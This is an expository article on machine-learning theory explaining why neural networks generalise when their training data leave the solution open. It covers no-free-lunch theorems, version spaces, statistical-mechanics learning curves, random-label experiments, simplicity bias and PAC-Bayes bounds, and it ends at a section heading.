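# Why neural networks generalise as intended when their training data leave the solution open

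## How training data leave the solution open

In machine learning, generalisation is how well a trained system performs on inputs that were absent from its training. In supervised learning, the most common arrangement, a developer collects examples, each an input with a label (such as a photograph with the word "cat"), and adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. Neural networks, the dominant kind of model today, usually go on to label new photographs correctly. This is surprising because the examples alone never determine how a network should label a photograph outside the collection.

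A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called its weights. With weights w, it maps an input x to an output f(x; w). Each setting of w gives one function from inputs to outputs, called a *hypothesis*. Several settings can give the same hypothesis. For example, swapping two internal units along with all their connections leaves every output unchanged. Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share of fresh inputs that it gets wrong. Isola (2024), in *NN Generalization*, a lecture for a deep learning course at MIT, explains that training lowers the average loss over the training examples, while the developer wants a low average loss over the whole distribution that produced them. A lookup table that stores every training pair would fit the training examples perfectly but have no answer for a new input.

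A hypothesis that gives the right answer on every training example is *data-consistent*. It is also called a fitting solution or an interpolator. The *version space* is the set of all such hypotheses. The *intended solution* is the function the designers wanted, including its behaviour on inputs outside the training data. The version space contains this function if the labels are correct and the network is flexible enough. *Underdetermination* means that the version space also contains other functions, which disagree with the intended solution on some inputs outside the training data.

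The classical remedy is to have few candidate hypotheses and plenty of data. A hypothesis with true error e fits n independent examples with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Given a million hypotheses and 1,000 examples, the chance that any hypothesis wrong on 5% or more of inputs fits every example is below one in 10¹⁶, so a hypothesis that does fit them all is almost certainly wrong on less than 5% of inputs. Large networks don't limit the candidates in this way. They can often fit even randomly assigned labels, and a class that rich always contains functions that fit the training data but do badly on other inputs. Something other than a small number of candidates must explain why developers seldom end up with one of these functions.

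### A three-bit example

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. A bowl of oatmeal has three binary features (temperature, colour, smell), so there are eight possible bowls, from 000 to 111. Each is either tasty (T) or not (N). A hypothesis labels all eight bowls, so there are 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses.

Suppose the training set contains six bowls, 000, 001, 010, 100, 011 and 101, all labelled N. These labels eliminate 252 hypotheses and leave four. All four have zero training error, so the six bowls cannot distinguish between them. They differ only on the two unseen bowls, 110 and 111, which they label NN, NT, TN and TT.

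If the intended solution is NN and the four surviving hypotheses have equal weight, their accuracies on the two unseen bowls are 100%, 50%, 50% and 0%. The mean is 50%, the same as random guessing. Over all eight bowls, the accuracies are 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 75%, with a mean of 87.5%. The hypotheses and their weights are the same in both calculations. Only the *evaluation measure* differs, which is the combination of the input distribution and the error rule used for scoring. Asking whether most fitting solutions are good therefore requires specifying an evaluation measure.

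This gap is mostly due to the tiny input space, where the six memorised bowls make up three quarters of the exam. For n examples with m binary features, drawn uniformly, Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a bound of n/2ᵐ on the expected difference between error over all inputs and error over only the unseen ones. With 40 features and fewer than a million examples, the bound is below about one in a million. In realistic problems, then, it rarely matters whether the test includes old inputs, but it matters a great deal which new ones it includes.

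Equal weighting was also a choice. A *prior measure* gives each hypothesis a probability before any data are seen, and a popular one favours simple functions. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) define simplicity through Kolmogorov complexity, K(h), the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that produces h. They consider a prior proportional to 2 to the power −K(h), so each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. (Strictly, they use a variant of K suited to self-delimiting programs.) Nobody can compute K in general, but for oatmeal we can use a crude substitute, the number of variables in the shortest formula built from "and", "or" and "not". NN is a constant, so its formula uses no variables. TT is "the first two features are both 1", which uses two, while NT and TN each use all three. The resulting weights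 of 1, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 rescale to 2/3 for NN, 1/6 for TT and 1/12 each for NT and TN.

Expected accuracy now depends on which survivor is the intended one:

| Intended labels on 110 and 111 | Equal weights, unseen bowls | Equal weights, all bowls | Simplicity weights, unseen bowls | Simplicity weights, all bowls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 50% | 87.5% | 75% | 93.75% |
| NT | 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
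| TN | 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
| TT | 50% | 87.5% | 25% | 81.25% |

The preference for simplicity gains 25 points on unseen bowls if the world is as simple as it looks in the formula language, and loses 25 if bowls 110 and 111 are both tasty. What counts as simple also depends on the language. A language with a very short word for "the first two features are both 1" would put most of the weight on TT.

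A network's architecture imposes its own prior over functions, partly by ruling some out. A single threshold unit, which adds up weighted inputs and outputs T if the total exceeds a cutoff, can compute only 104 of the 256 functions, so the other 152 get probability zero however one draws its weights. All four functions that fit the training data are among the 104, so the choice between them depends on how much probability the prior gives each one.

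### What the no-free-lunch result rules out

The column for simplicity weights on unseen bowls again averages 50%. This is a small example of the no-free-lunch result, whose best-known version is in David Wolpert's 1996 paper, *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Consider the case where there are two possible labels and each prediction is scored as right or wrong. If the true labelling is drawn uniformly from all possible labellings, then for any training set that leaves out some inputs, every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on those inputs. This is because the labels of unseen inputs are independent fair coin flips, even given the training labels, so no algorithm can predict them better than chance.

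The result covers even perverse procedures such as anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation holds back part of the data and keeps whichever candidate method does best on that part, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. The two perform equally well under the uniform average.

Tom Mitchell had made the underlying point sixteen years earlier, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980). He considered a learner that admits every possible hypothesis and has only consistency with the examples as a reason to prefer one to another. For any unseen input, exactly half of the hypotheses that fit the examples (the version space) give each answer, as with the two missing bowls, so the learner can classify only what it has already seen. To generalise, it needs something to break the tie, which Mitchell called bias. *Inductive bias* now means anything that makes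 a learner prefer one data-consistent hypothesis to another, and the term does not imply unfairness.

The theorem's use of a uniform average has led to a dispute over how much it shows about actual learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, object that a uniform distribution over labellings amounts to assuming a world in which past examples carry no information about new ones, so the tie between all methods there doesn't show how they compare in the actual world. Wolpert had argued in 1996 that the user of an algorithm has the burden of showing that the real distribution suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden lies on whoever posits the uniform distribution. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes that distribution as a tool for proving things and denies that using it in the theorems amounts to advocating it. Wolpert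 takes the theorems' lasting content to be that a learner's performance off the training set depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of targets it meets.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, at least on why networks generalise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept a weaker claim, which needs no uniform average, that any algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. So the theorem does rule out proving, without assumptions about the task, that a given learner beats chance on unseen inputs. It also rules out any explanation of generalisation that would apply equally well to every conceivable labelling.

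It leaves room for guarantees of another kind. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard one: with n examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

If a hypothesis with a 1,000-bit description fits 50,000 examples, the bound gives 99% confidence that its true error is at most about 8.4%. The bound holds whatever the true labelling is. This is consistent with Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem because the bound only helps if a short hypothesis fits the data, and one almost never does when the labels are uniformly random. At most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of strings have a description k bits shorter than themselves. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several real datasets, including the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the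 savings were large enough to reject uniformly random labels with very high confidence. This is good evidence about the tasks people have collected so far, but expecting the next task to resemble them is itself an inductive inference, so Hume's problem of induction remains.

Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem holds the learner fixed and averages over possible truths, whereas counting the solutions that fit the data holds the truth fixed and averages over the learner's hypotheses. The two averages are easy to confuse because both come to 50% on the unseen bowls in the oatmeal example. The claim that most networks that fit the data generalise badly does not follow from the theorem, because it needs a prior measure over hypotheses, which the theorem does not include. The theorem also does not identify where a learner's useful bias lies, because it treats the learner as a single map from data to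 hypothesis. That bias could lie in the architecture, in the way developers draw the initial weights, or in the training algorithm.

### The distribution of error among fitting solutions

One way to find where the bias comes from is to remove the training algorithm. *Guess and check* does this by drawing all the weights at random from a prior, testing the network on the training set, and repeating until a network makes no mistakes. When outputs are real numbers and an exact fit has probability zero, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) accepts the first draw whose training loss falls below a small threshold. The procedure is equivalent to a single draw from the prior conditioned on fitting the data. The data only filter the draws, so any tendency of the accepted network to generalise comes from the prior and the filter together.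 Ordinary training instead uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and changes them step by step in the direction that lowers the training loss.

Guess and check is not a practical way to train a useful network. A uniformly random labelling matches n binary labels with probability 1/2ⁿ, the baseline in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). For the six bowls, this is 1/64, which agrees with the count of 4 survivors out of 256. Matching 100 labels would take about 10³⁰ draws on average. Random networks are not uniformly random functions, so their success rate can be higher or lower than the baseline. According to the same paper, they may be biased towards constant outputs, which can put them below the baseline when there are few examples.

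The *typical solution* is the kind that guess and check returns with high probability. It depends on the prior, so drawing weights uniformly from a sphere may give a different typical solution than drawing every function with equal probability.

Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, turn this into a curve. Let P be the prior measure and fix a training set. Then

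R(e) = P(hypothesis fits the data and has test error at most e) / P(hypothesis fits the data).

R(e) is the share of the version space, weighted by the prior, with error no greater than e. With NN as the intended solution and error scored on the two unseen bowls, equal weighting gives R(0) = 1/4, R(0.5) = 3/4 and R(1) = 1, while simplicity weighting gives 2/3, 5/6 and 1. Neither curve has a single typical error, because the mass is spread across different error values. If R(e) climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around one value, almost every fitting solution has about that error, even if a few have much larger errors. Much of classical learning theory bounds the error of the worst hypothesis that fits, at the far right end of the curve, but real training procedures may never produce such a hypothesis.

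The curve lets us split the question of why networks generalise into questions that can have different answers. One is whether the typical solution is good, in the sense that R(e) is already close to 1 at a small e. According to the *volume hypothesis*, this is true of neural networks because, among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well have far greater probability under the prior than those that do not. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes recent experiments on the hypothesis as seemingly contradictory.

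The trained network's position on the curve shows whether training picked something better than typical. If its error is e* and R(e*) = 0.01, only 1% of the version space does as well or better, and much of the result is due to gradient descent. If R(e*) is about one half, random draws would have served as well, ignoring the compute required. A network can generalise very well in either case, so its test score alone doesn't show whether training did better than a random draw.

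Either answer can change under *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs met in training and those met later. The version space and the prior stay the same, but the evaluation measure changes, so R(e) must be recalculated. Suppose the intended solution is NN and training has produced TT. Over all eight bowls, its error is 25%. If the kitchen then starts serving only bowls whose first two features are both 1, the error rises to 100%, even though the network's weights are unchanged.

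## Averaging over every network that fits, 1987 to 1996

By the late 1980s, two research traditions were studying how many examples a network needs, each looking at a different part of the curve R(e). Statisticians and computer scientists studied its far right end, which represents the worst hypothesis that fits the data. Physicists, who had long described large collections of particles by their average behaviour, treated all the networks that fit a training set as another such collection and calculated the error of an average member.

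The version space, the set of rules that agree with every training example, can be very large. Hertz, Krogh and Palmer (1991), in *Introduction to the Theory of Neural Computation*, consider a rule with 30 binary inputs and a training set of 1,000 examples. More than 2 to the power of one billion rules agree with every example. They add that the rules people care about, and the rules a network of reasonable size can represent, are a tiny and special subset of these.

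### Guarantees for the worst case

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published the central result of worst-case theory in 1971. It relies on counting the labellings that a class of hypotheses can produce. There are 2ᵐ ways to put binary labels on m inputs, and a flexible class can produce all of them while m is small. The largest m for which it can do so, on some set of m inputs, is the class's *VC dimension*, d. Past that point the number of labellings is at most mᵈ + 1, which grows far more slowly than 2ᵐ. As Hertz and colleagues present it, the result is that, with m training examples,

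P(some hypothesis has training and true accuracy more than e apart) ≤ 4 × L(2m) × exp(−e²m/8),

where L(2m) is the largest number of labellings the class can produce on 2m inputs. The left side covers every hypothesis in the class at once, so the guarantee holds for whichever one a training algorithm picks.

This guarantee requires a very large number of examples. A perceptron is the single threshold unit of the oatmeal example, and with N weights and a fixed cutoff its VC dimension is N. Suppose N = 100 and we want 99% confidence that every perceptron that fits the data errs on at most 10% of inputs. With the polynomial limit on L, the inequality requires about 1.2 million examples.

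The bound is sharper when some hypothesis in the class is exactly right. The error of any hypothesis that fits the data is then at most about d/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996) point out in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that even these bounds are vacuous when there are fewer examples than the VC dimension. Yet experimenters working on handwritten characters had sometimes obtained good results with considerably fewer examples than weights. The bounds are still correct. For any class of hypotheses, some distribution of inputs makes the worst case nearly as bad as they allow, so a theory that covers every distribution can't do much better.

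### How examples filter the hypotheses

The physicists fixed the intended solution and the distribution of inputs, then calculated how the prior measure changes as examples arrive. Denker, Schwartz and colleagues (1987) defined memorisation and generalisation for layered networks in *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization*. Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990) found in *Exhaustive Learning* that a network's average performance after m examples depends only on how accuracy varies across the networks before training.

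The derivation is short. Let g be the probability that a hypothesis gives the right answer on a random input, which is one minus its true error. Let ρ₀(g) be the density of g among networks drawn from the prior. A hypothesis with accuracy g fits m independent examples with probability gᵐ, so on average the examples shrink the prior mass at accuracy g by that factor. Dividing by the total mass that remains gives the density among the networks that fit:

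ρₘ(g) = gᵐ ρ₀(g) / ∫ xᵐ ρ₀(x) dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

Their mean accuracy is

G(m) = ∫ gᵐ⁺¹ ρ₀(g) dg / ∫ gᵐ ρ₀(g) dg.

The denominator is the average chance that guess and check accepts a draw when there are m examples, and the numerator is the same chance with m + 1 examples. The formula does not include a training algorithm.

Schwartz and colleagues could check this on networks with binary weights because there are finitely many of them. The networks' task was to decide whether a row of 9 to 11 bits contained two or more separate clumps of ones. Schwartz and colleagues estimated ρ₀ by enumeration, put it into the formula and compared the result with a learning curve they had calculated directly. According to Hertz and colleagues, the two curves had the same shape but differed in their exact values because numerical errors had accumulated in the estimate of ρ₀.

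### Good solutions and the intended one

Suppose a prior gives a share of 10⁻⁶ to the intended solution (g = 1), a share of 10⁻³ to near misses that are right on 99% of inputs, and the rest to hypotheses no better than a coin flip (g = 0.5). The formula gives these shares of the mass that survives:

| Examples | Coin flips (g = 0.5) | Near misses (g = 0.99) | Intended solution (g = 1) | Mean accuracy |
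|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 50.05% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 48.1% | 0.05% | 73.6% |
| 30 | 0.0001% | 99.86% | 0.14% | 99.0% |
| 688 | about 0 | 49.8% | 50.2% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 4.1% | 95.9% | 99.96% |

If 999 in 1,000 networks label inputs at random before training and the rest are 99% accurate, almost all the networks that fit 30 examples will be accurate ones. Each example rules out half of the remaining random networks but only 1% of the accurate ones, so the random networks stop outnumbering the accurate ones after about ten examples. Drawing networks at random until one fits all 30 examples would take about 1,350 draws. It would take about a billion if every labelling of the 30 inputs were equally likely.

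Identifying the intended solution takes many more examples than selecting a good one. The intended solution overtakes the near misses only after about 690 examples, because they agree on 99 inputs out of 100. In general, a solution with no errors needs about ln(r)/e examples to overtake a group that has error e and r times as much prior mass. If the near misses erred on one input in 10,000, the intended solution would need about 69,000 examples to overtake them, and the extra examples would improve accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

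The figure of 690 assumes that the total surviving mass is about the same for nearly every training set, a property that physicists call *self-averaging*. A hypothesis either fits a particular training set or doesn't, and gᵐ averages that result over possible training sets. The formula therefore divides one average by another, although the quantity of interest is the average of the ratio. Hertz and colleagues state the assumption and expect it to hold as long as the examples are few compared with the number of possible inputs.

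The formula can fail even then. Suppose a single function holds the whole near-miss share. After 300 examples the formula gives that function 98% of the surviving mass, but in 95% of training sets it has already made a mistake and been ruled out, leaving the intended solution with nearly all the mass. If the share belongs instead to a million functions whose mistakes are unrelated, about 49,000 of them survive 300 examples in almost every training set, and the formula is accurate. The slow overtaking is therefore realistic only when many functions are nearly right in different ways. That seems plausible for a large network, though the formula is no evidence for it.

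However, more examples can't separate two functions that agree on every input the training distribution can produce. Both have g = 1, so gᵐ is 1 for both at every m. Suppose the kitchen serves only the six bowls from the earlier training set. After a million servings, the four hypotheses NN, NT, TN and TT all still fit, and the odds between them are still the prior odds, which are 4 to 1 for NN over TT under simplicity weighting. Almost the same is true of two functions that differ only on inputs that turn up once in a billion draws. The argument explains why a typical fitting solution may do well on inputs like those in training, but it doesn't apply to other inputs.

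### Learning curves as a contest

A learning curve shows how error falls as the number of examples grows. Its shape depends on ρ₀ near g = 1. Hertz and colleagues show that if there is a gap in accuracy between the perfect hypotheses and the next best, mean error eventually shrinks exponentially, as in the example above, where the gap is 1%. If accuracies run continuously up to 1, mean error shrinks like 1/m. For example, when every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally common at the start, the mean error after m examples is exactly 1/(m + 2).

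Haussler and colleagues turned this into a contest between two quantities. They sorted a finite class of hypotheses into shells, each holding all the hypotheses with the same true error. If a shell contains Q hypotheses with error e, the average number that survive m examples is

Q(1 − e)ᵐ = exp[ln Q − m × (−ln(1 − e))].

The first term in the exponent, ln Q, is an entropy, which measures how many hypotheses there are. The second is an energy, a penalty from the data that grows with every example. A shell empties when the penalty exceeds the entropy. Worst-case theory in its simplest form treats every hypothesis with error above some threshold as if its error were at the threshold, so it doesn't account for how quickly hypotheses with much higher error disappear.

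For a perceptron with continuous weights, the error falls steadily as examples are added. If the inputs favour no direction in space, the error is proportional to the angle between the perceptron's weights and the intended ones. With N weights, the amount of weight space near a small error e is proportional to e to the power N − 2, so very little of the space is close to the intended solution. Training on m examples multiplies this amount by roughly exp(−me), and the product peaks near e = N/m. The error is therefore about 10% with ten examples per weight and about 1% with a hundred. The constant is approximate, because this calculation relies on self-averaging. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990) derived the same 1/m form in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, for networks whose training error varies smoothly with continuous weights.

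A typical perceptron with 100 weights therefore reaches 10% error after roughly 1,000 examples, while the general worst-case guarantee requires 1.2 million. Much of this difference comes from loose constants and from using a bound that doesn't assume a perfect hypothesis exists. The sharper worst-case bound, which does assume this, also falls roughly like 1/m, so in this problem the two theories largely agree about the shape of the curve, though not about the amount of data needed.

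They disagree about the shape when each weight can only be +1 or −1. Changing one weight of such a *binary perceptron* then changes its answers on a sizeable share of inputs, so no hypothesis lies very close to the intended one. With 100 weights, the shells are as follows:

| Weights that differ from the intended ones | Hypotheses in the shell | Error | Examples until fewer than one survives on average |
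|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.4% | about 70 |
| 5 | 75 million | 14.4% | about 117 |
| 16 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 26.2% | about 137 |
| 50 | 10²⁹ | 50% | about 96 |

The last hypotheses to be ruled out are those with intermediate error, around 26%. Hypotheses with 50% error are the most numerous, but each example removes half of them. The hypotheses closest to the intended solution are hard to rule out individually, but there are only 100 of them. Once the data have removed the enormous group at around 26%, only the intended solution remains, so error drops suddenly to zero without passing through 10% or 5%. Physicists call this a phase transition, like the freezing of water.

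As the number of weights grows, Haussler and colleagues' bound on the error of any fitting hypothesis falls from about 25% to zero at 1.448 examples per weight. Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida had already found where this drop occurs, and Haussler and colleagues extended the bound to the whole learning curve. They also report a figure of 1.245 examples per weight for a hypothesis drawn at random from the version space. That figure comes from the replica method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets. Opper and Kinzel (1996) used the method in *Statistical Mechanics of Generalization* to solve various perceptron problems.

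The two figures differ because 1.448 is based on the average number of survivors. Similar hypotheses tend to survive the same training sets, so a few unusual training sets leave huge numbers of survivors and pull the average up. The replica method describes the typical training set instead. In the 1990s it still relied on swapping two limits without rigorous justification, but exhaustive computer counts for perceptrons with up to 32 weights gave results consistent with it.

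The jump comes close to the minimum number of examples any method would need to identify the rule. A binary label carries at most one bit, and specifying N binary weights takes N bits, so identifying the rule takes at least one example per weight. The standard worst-case bound allows errors until the number of examples reaches about N to the power 1.5. For 100 weights, that bound gives on the order of 1,000 examples, while the replica calculation gives about 125.

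Beyond the transition, only one hypothesis fits the data, but a training algorithm may still fail to find it. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that, for intermediate numbers of examples, perfect generalisation coexists with a metastable spin-glass state, a set of poor weight settings in which a search can stay trapped for a long time.

The sudden drop in error also depends on the network being able to represent the intended solution. Haussler and colleagues repeated their analysis for binary perceptrons that could not represent the target exactly. When even the best perceptron erred on more than about 1.2% of inputs, their bound no longer showed a sudden drop, and error declined smoothly.

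In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) had studied the same complication in a more general setting. They used a Gibbs distribution over networks, in which higher training error makes a network less probable. A temperature sets how strong this penalty is, and at zero temperature only the networks with the lowest training error remain. When no network in the class could represent the target, the averaging approximation generally gave learning curves of the wrong shape. They also found that raising the temperature didn't always raise the error on new inputs, so the closest fit to the training data was not always best.

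### Why the approach lost ground

In 2020, Theisen and colleagues described the statistical-mechanics view as less common in learning theory than it had been. Its practitioners had already identified several reasons why others might not adopt it.

ρ₀ depends on the task as well as the network. Haussler and colleagues illustrate this with rules of the form "answer yes if all the variables on this list are 1". Suppose the inputs are random strings of N bits and the right answer is always yes. Any variable that is 0 in an example can't be on the list, so each example rules out about half of the remaining variables. With 1,024 variables, about ten examples are enough to identify the rule. If the right answer is always no, the hypotheses and inputs are the same, but error declines gradually, with no jump. To predict the learning curve, a developer would need to know the rule the network was supposed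 to learn as well as the distribution of inputs.

The VC dimension depends only on the class of hypotheses. Vapnik had also turned his bounds into a practical method, structural risk minimisation, for deciding how much extra complexity to accept for a better fit to the data. Haussler and colleagues had no equivalent method and called their theory "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

Another obstacle was that their proofs covered only finite classes, because the sum over surviving hypotheses diverges when there are infinitely many. Most real networks have continuous weights, so they form infinite classes. They also knew of few natural infinite classes whose learning curves did not follow a power law. For classes with power-law curves, worst-case theory already seemed to give roughly the right shape with less work.

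Hertz and colleagues cautioned that training follows a path through weight space and may favour some regions that fit the data over others, so an average over all fitting networks could describe networks that training never produces. They thought a suitable prior might capture part of this preference but probably not all of it, and gave this limitation as a reason to study the worst case as well.

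That is a fair objection to using G(m) to predict how a trained network will generalise. It is a weaker argument for worst-case theory, because that theory's guarantees were vacuous for networks that already worked in practice with more weights than examples. The average at least provides a baseline for judging what training adds. To calculate that baseline for a large network, researchers needed to know how much of the prior lay near g = 1, which they could find by enumeration only for very small networks.

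## Random weights favour simple functions, 2017 to 2025

A simple experiment on image classifiers made the gap between worst-case guarantees and networks' performance in practice much clearer. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on photographs with their true labels, then trained the same networks on the same photographs with random labels. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. The results below are from runs without regularisers, the usual measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

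| Network and data | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
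| Inception V3, ImageNet | not given | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Random labels are unrelated to the images, so test accuracy can't beat chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet. The networks still memorised nearly all of the labels, with the same training settings and only modestly more training time. They could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fit the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

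A bound on the gap between training and test accuracy that depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm and the training images is the same for true and random labels. The small Inception network has a gap of 90 percentage points on random labels, so any correct bound of this kind must be at least 90 points. It therefore can't explain why the gap on true labels is only 14 points.

The VC dimension and Rademacher complexity don't depend on the labels in the training data. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best hypothesis in a class can match random labels, averaged over many random labellings. The experiment measures it almost directly, and the result is near the maximum, where the bound is useless. Uniform stability, a property of the training algorithm, doesn't depend on the labels either. It measures how much the outcome can change when one training example is replaced.

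*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the classical account still fails if training reaches only a small part of what the architecture can represent. If the reachable functions formed a class of low capacity, training error would be close to true error for every labelling, and random labels would produce a high training error, but the training error on random labels was almost zero.

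Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can output any chosen numbers on n inputs of dimension d. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, such a network needs about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

Regularisers helped but were not essential. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and a penalty on large weights raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. Regularisers raised the ImageNet network's test accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%, but with two of them on, it still fit 91% of its random labels.

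Architecture made a larger difference on CIFAR-10. All three networks fit the true labels perfectly, but their test accuracies ranged from 52% to 86%. The network with the most weights did worst, and the number of weights doesn't explain the ranking. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters across the whole image, while the fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

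### From random weights to functions

A network that can represent almost any function may still favour some functions heavily. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) looked for such a preference in untrained networks. The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Drawing weights at random gives a prior over functions, in which P(f) is the share of draws that produce f.

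To measure P(f) by counting, they needed a network small enough for the same function to turn up repeatedly. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The units were ReLUs, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They checked that the network could express almost all of them.

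Valle Pérez and colleagues drew samples of up to ten billion functions and saw some functions again and again. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, the chance of any repeat in ten billion draws would be about 10⁻¹⁹. The r-th most common function appeared with a frequency close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, the most common function makes up about 1.1% of draws and the hundredth most common about 0.011%. Changing the distribution of the weights had little effect on this relationship. If the formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws can't measure probabilities far below 10⁻¹⁰.

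The common functions were also simple. The ideal measure of simplicity would again be Kolmogorov complexity, the length K(f) of the shortest program for f, but nobody can compute it in general. Proving that no shorter program works would require knowing what every shorter program does, and there is no general way to tell which ones ever finish. Changing the programming language can also change K by a fixed amount, which may be large compared with a table of 128 bits.

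Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore used an approximation, K̃(f). They listed a function's outputs on the 128 inputs in numerical order and measured how well a Lempel-Ziv compressor, which looks for repeated chunks, could shorten the list. A function that copies its last input bit gives 0101…, which compresses well although half of its outputs are ones. Every high-probability function had a low K̃(f). The size of the smallest logical formula for f gave a similar pattern, as did measures of how often the output changes when an input bit flips.

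### Why common functions must be simple

The pattern matches a bound from algorithmic information theory, which Dingle, Camargo and Louis had published in 2018 for a wide range of input-output maps:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f, so each additional bit of complexity lowers the upper bound on a function's probability by the same factor.

The argument is simplest for the exact K. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of weights could in principle calculate P and use a standard code to give each function f a binary codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so that more probable functions get shorter codewords. The codeword and a description of the network together specify f, so K(f) can exceed log₂(1/P(f)) only by about the length of that description. The description is short because it covers the architecture and the rule for drawing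 weights but not the weights themselves. A function that appears once in 1,000 draws needs only about ten bits in addition to this description.

The bound prevents complex functions from being common but doesn't require simple ones to be. A map that gave all 2¹²⁸ functions equal probability would satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that the theory doesn't prove that networks are biased, only that a bias would take this form. The evidence for the bias comes from sampling.

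In a larger test, they drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of images whose label can be changed by a slight alteration to the image. More probable labellings had lower ratios. This also suggests that random weights favour simple functions, but the result is narrower because it concerns labels on one sample of images and uses a different measure of complexity.

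### Turning prior mass into a bound on error

The physicists' formula for the average fitting network required the distribution of accuracy over the whole prior, which depends on the intended solution. PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, needs only one number that depends on the training data. Let U be the version space and P(U) its prior mass, which is also the chance that guess and check accepts a draw. Let ε be the average true error of a hypothesis drawn from the prior restricted to U. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

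−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

A large P(U) implies a small error because hypotheses with a large error are unlikely to fit all the training examples. A hypothesis whose true error is above some value e fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − e)ᵐ. All such hypotheses together have a prior mass of at most 1, so those that fit the examples have a mass below (1 − e)ᵐ on average. If P(U), the prior mass of the version space, is far larger than that, they can make up only a small part of the version space.

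For instance, with 1,000 examples, two possible labels and 99% confidence, the bound on the average error is 7.8% if random weights fit the data once in 10³⁰ draws. If all labellings are equally likely, P(U) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the bound is 50.6%, no better than a coin flip. The bound can therefore guarantee a low error even when a fit is far too rare to find by guessing.

This bound can separate true labels from random ones, which the capacity measures could not do. Each draw of weights produces exactly one labelling of the training inputs, so the values of P(U) over all 2ᵐ labellings add up to 1 and average 2⁻ᵐ. A prior can therefore raise P(U) for some labellings only by lowering it for others. For most random labellings P(U) is tiny, and the bound rightly gives no useful guarantee.

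Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(U) for larger networks using Gaussian processes, which describe the outputs of extremely wide networks with random weights. They report that the resulting bounds were relatively tight and tracked the true error on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The bound covers only the typical solution, so to apply it to trained networks, they had to assume that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, samples roughly uniformly from the weights that fit the training data.

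### Weakening the bias

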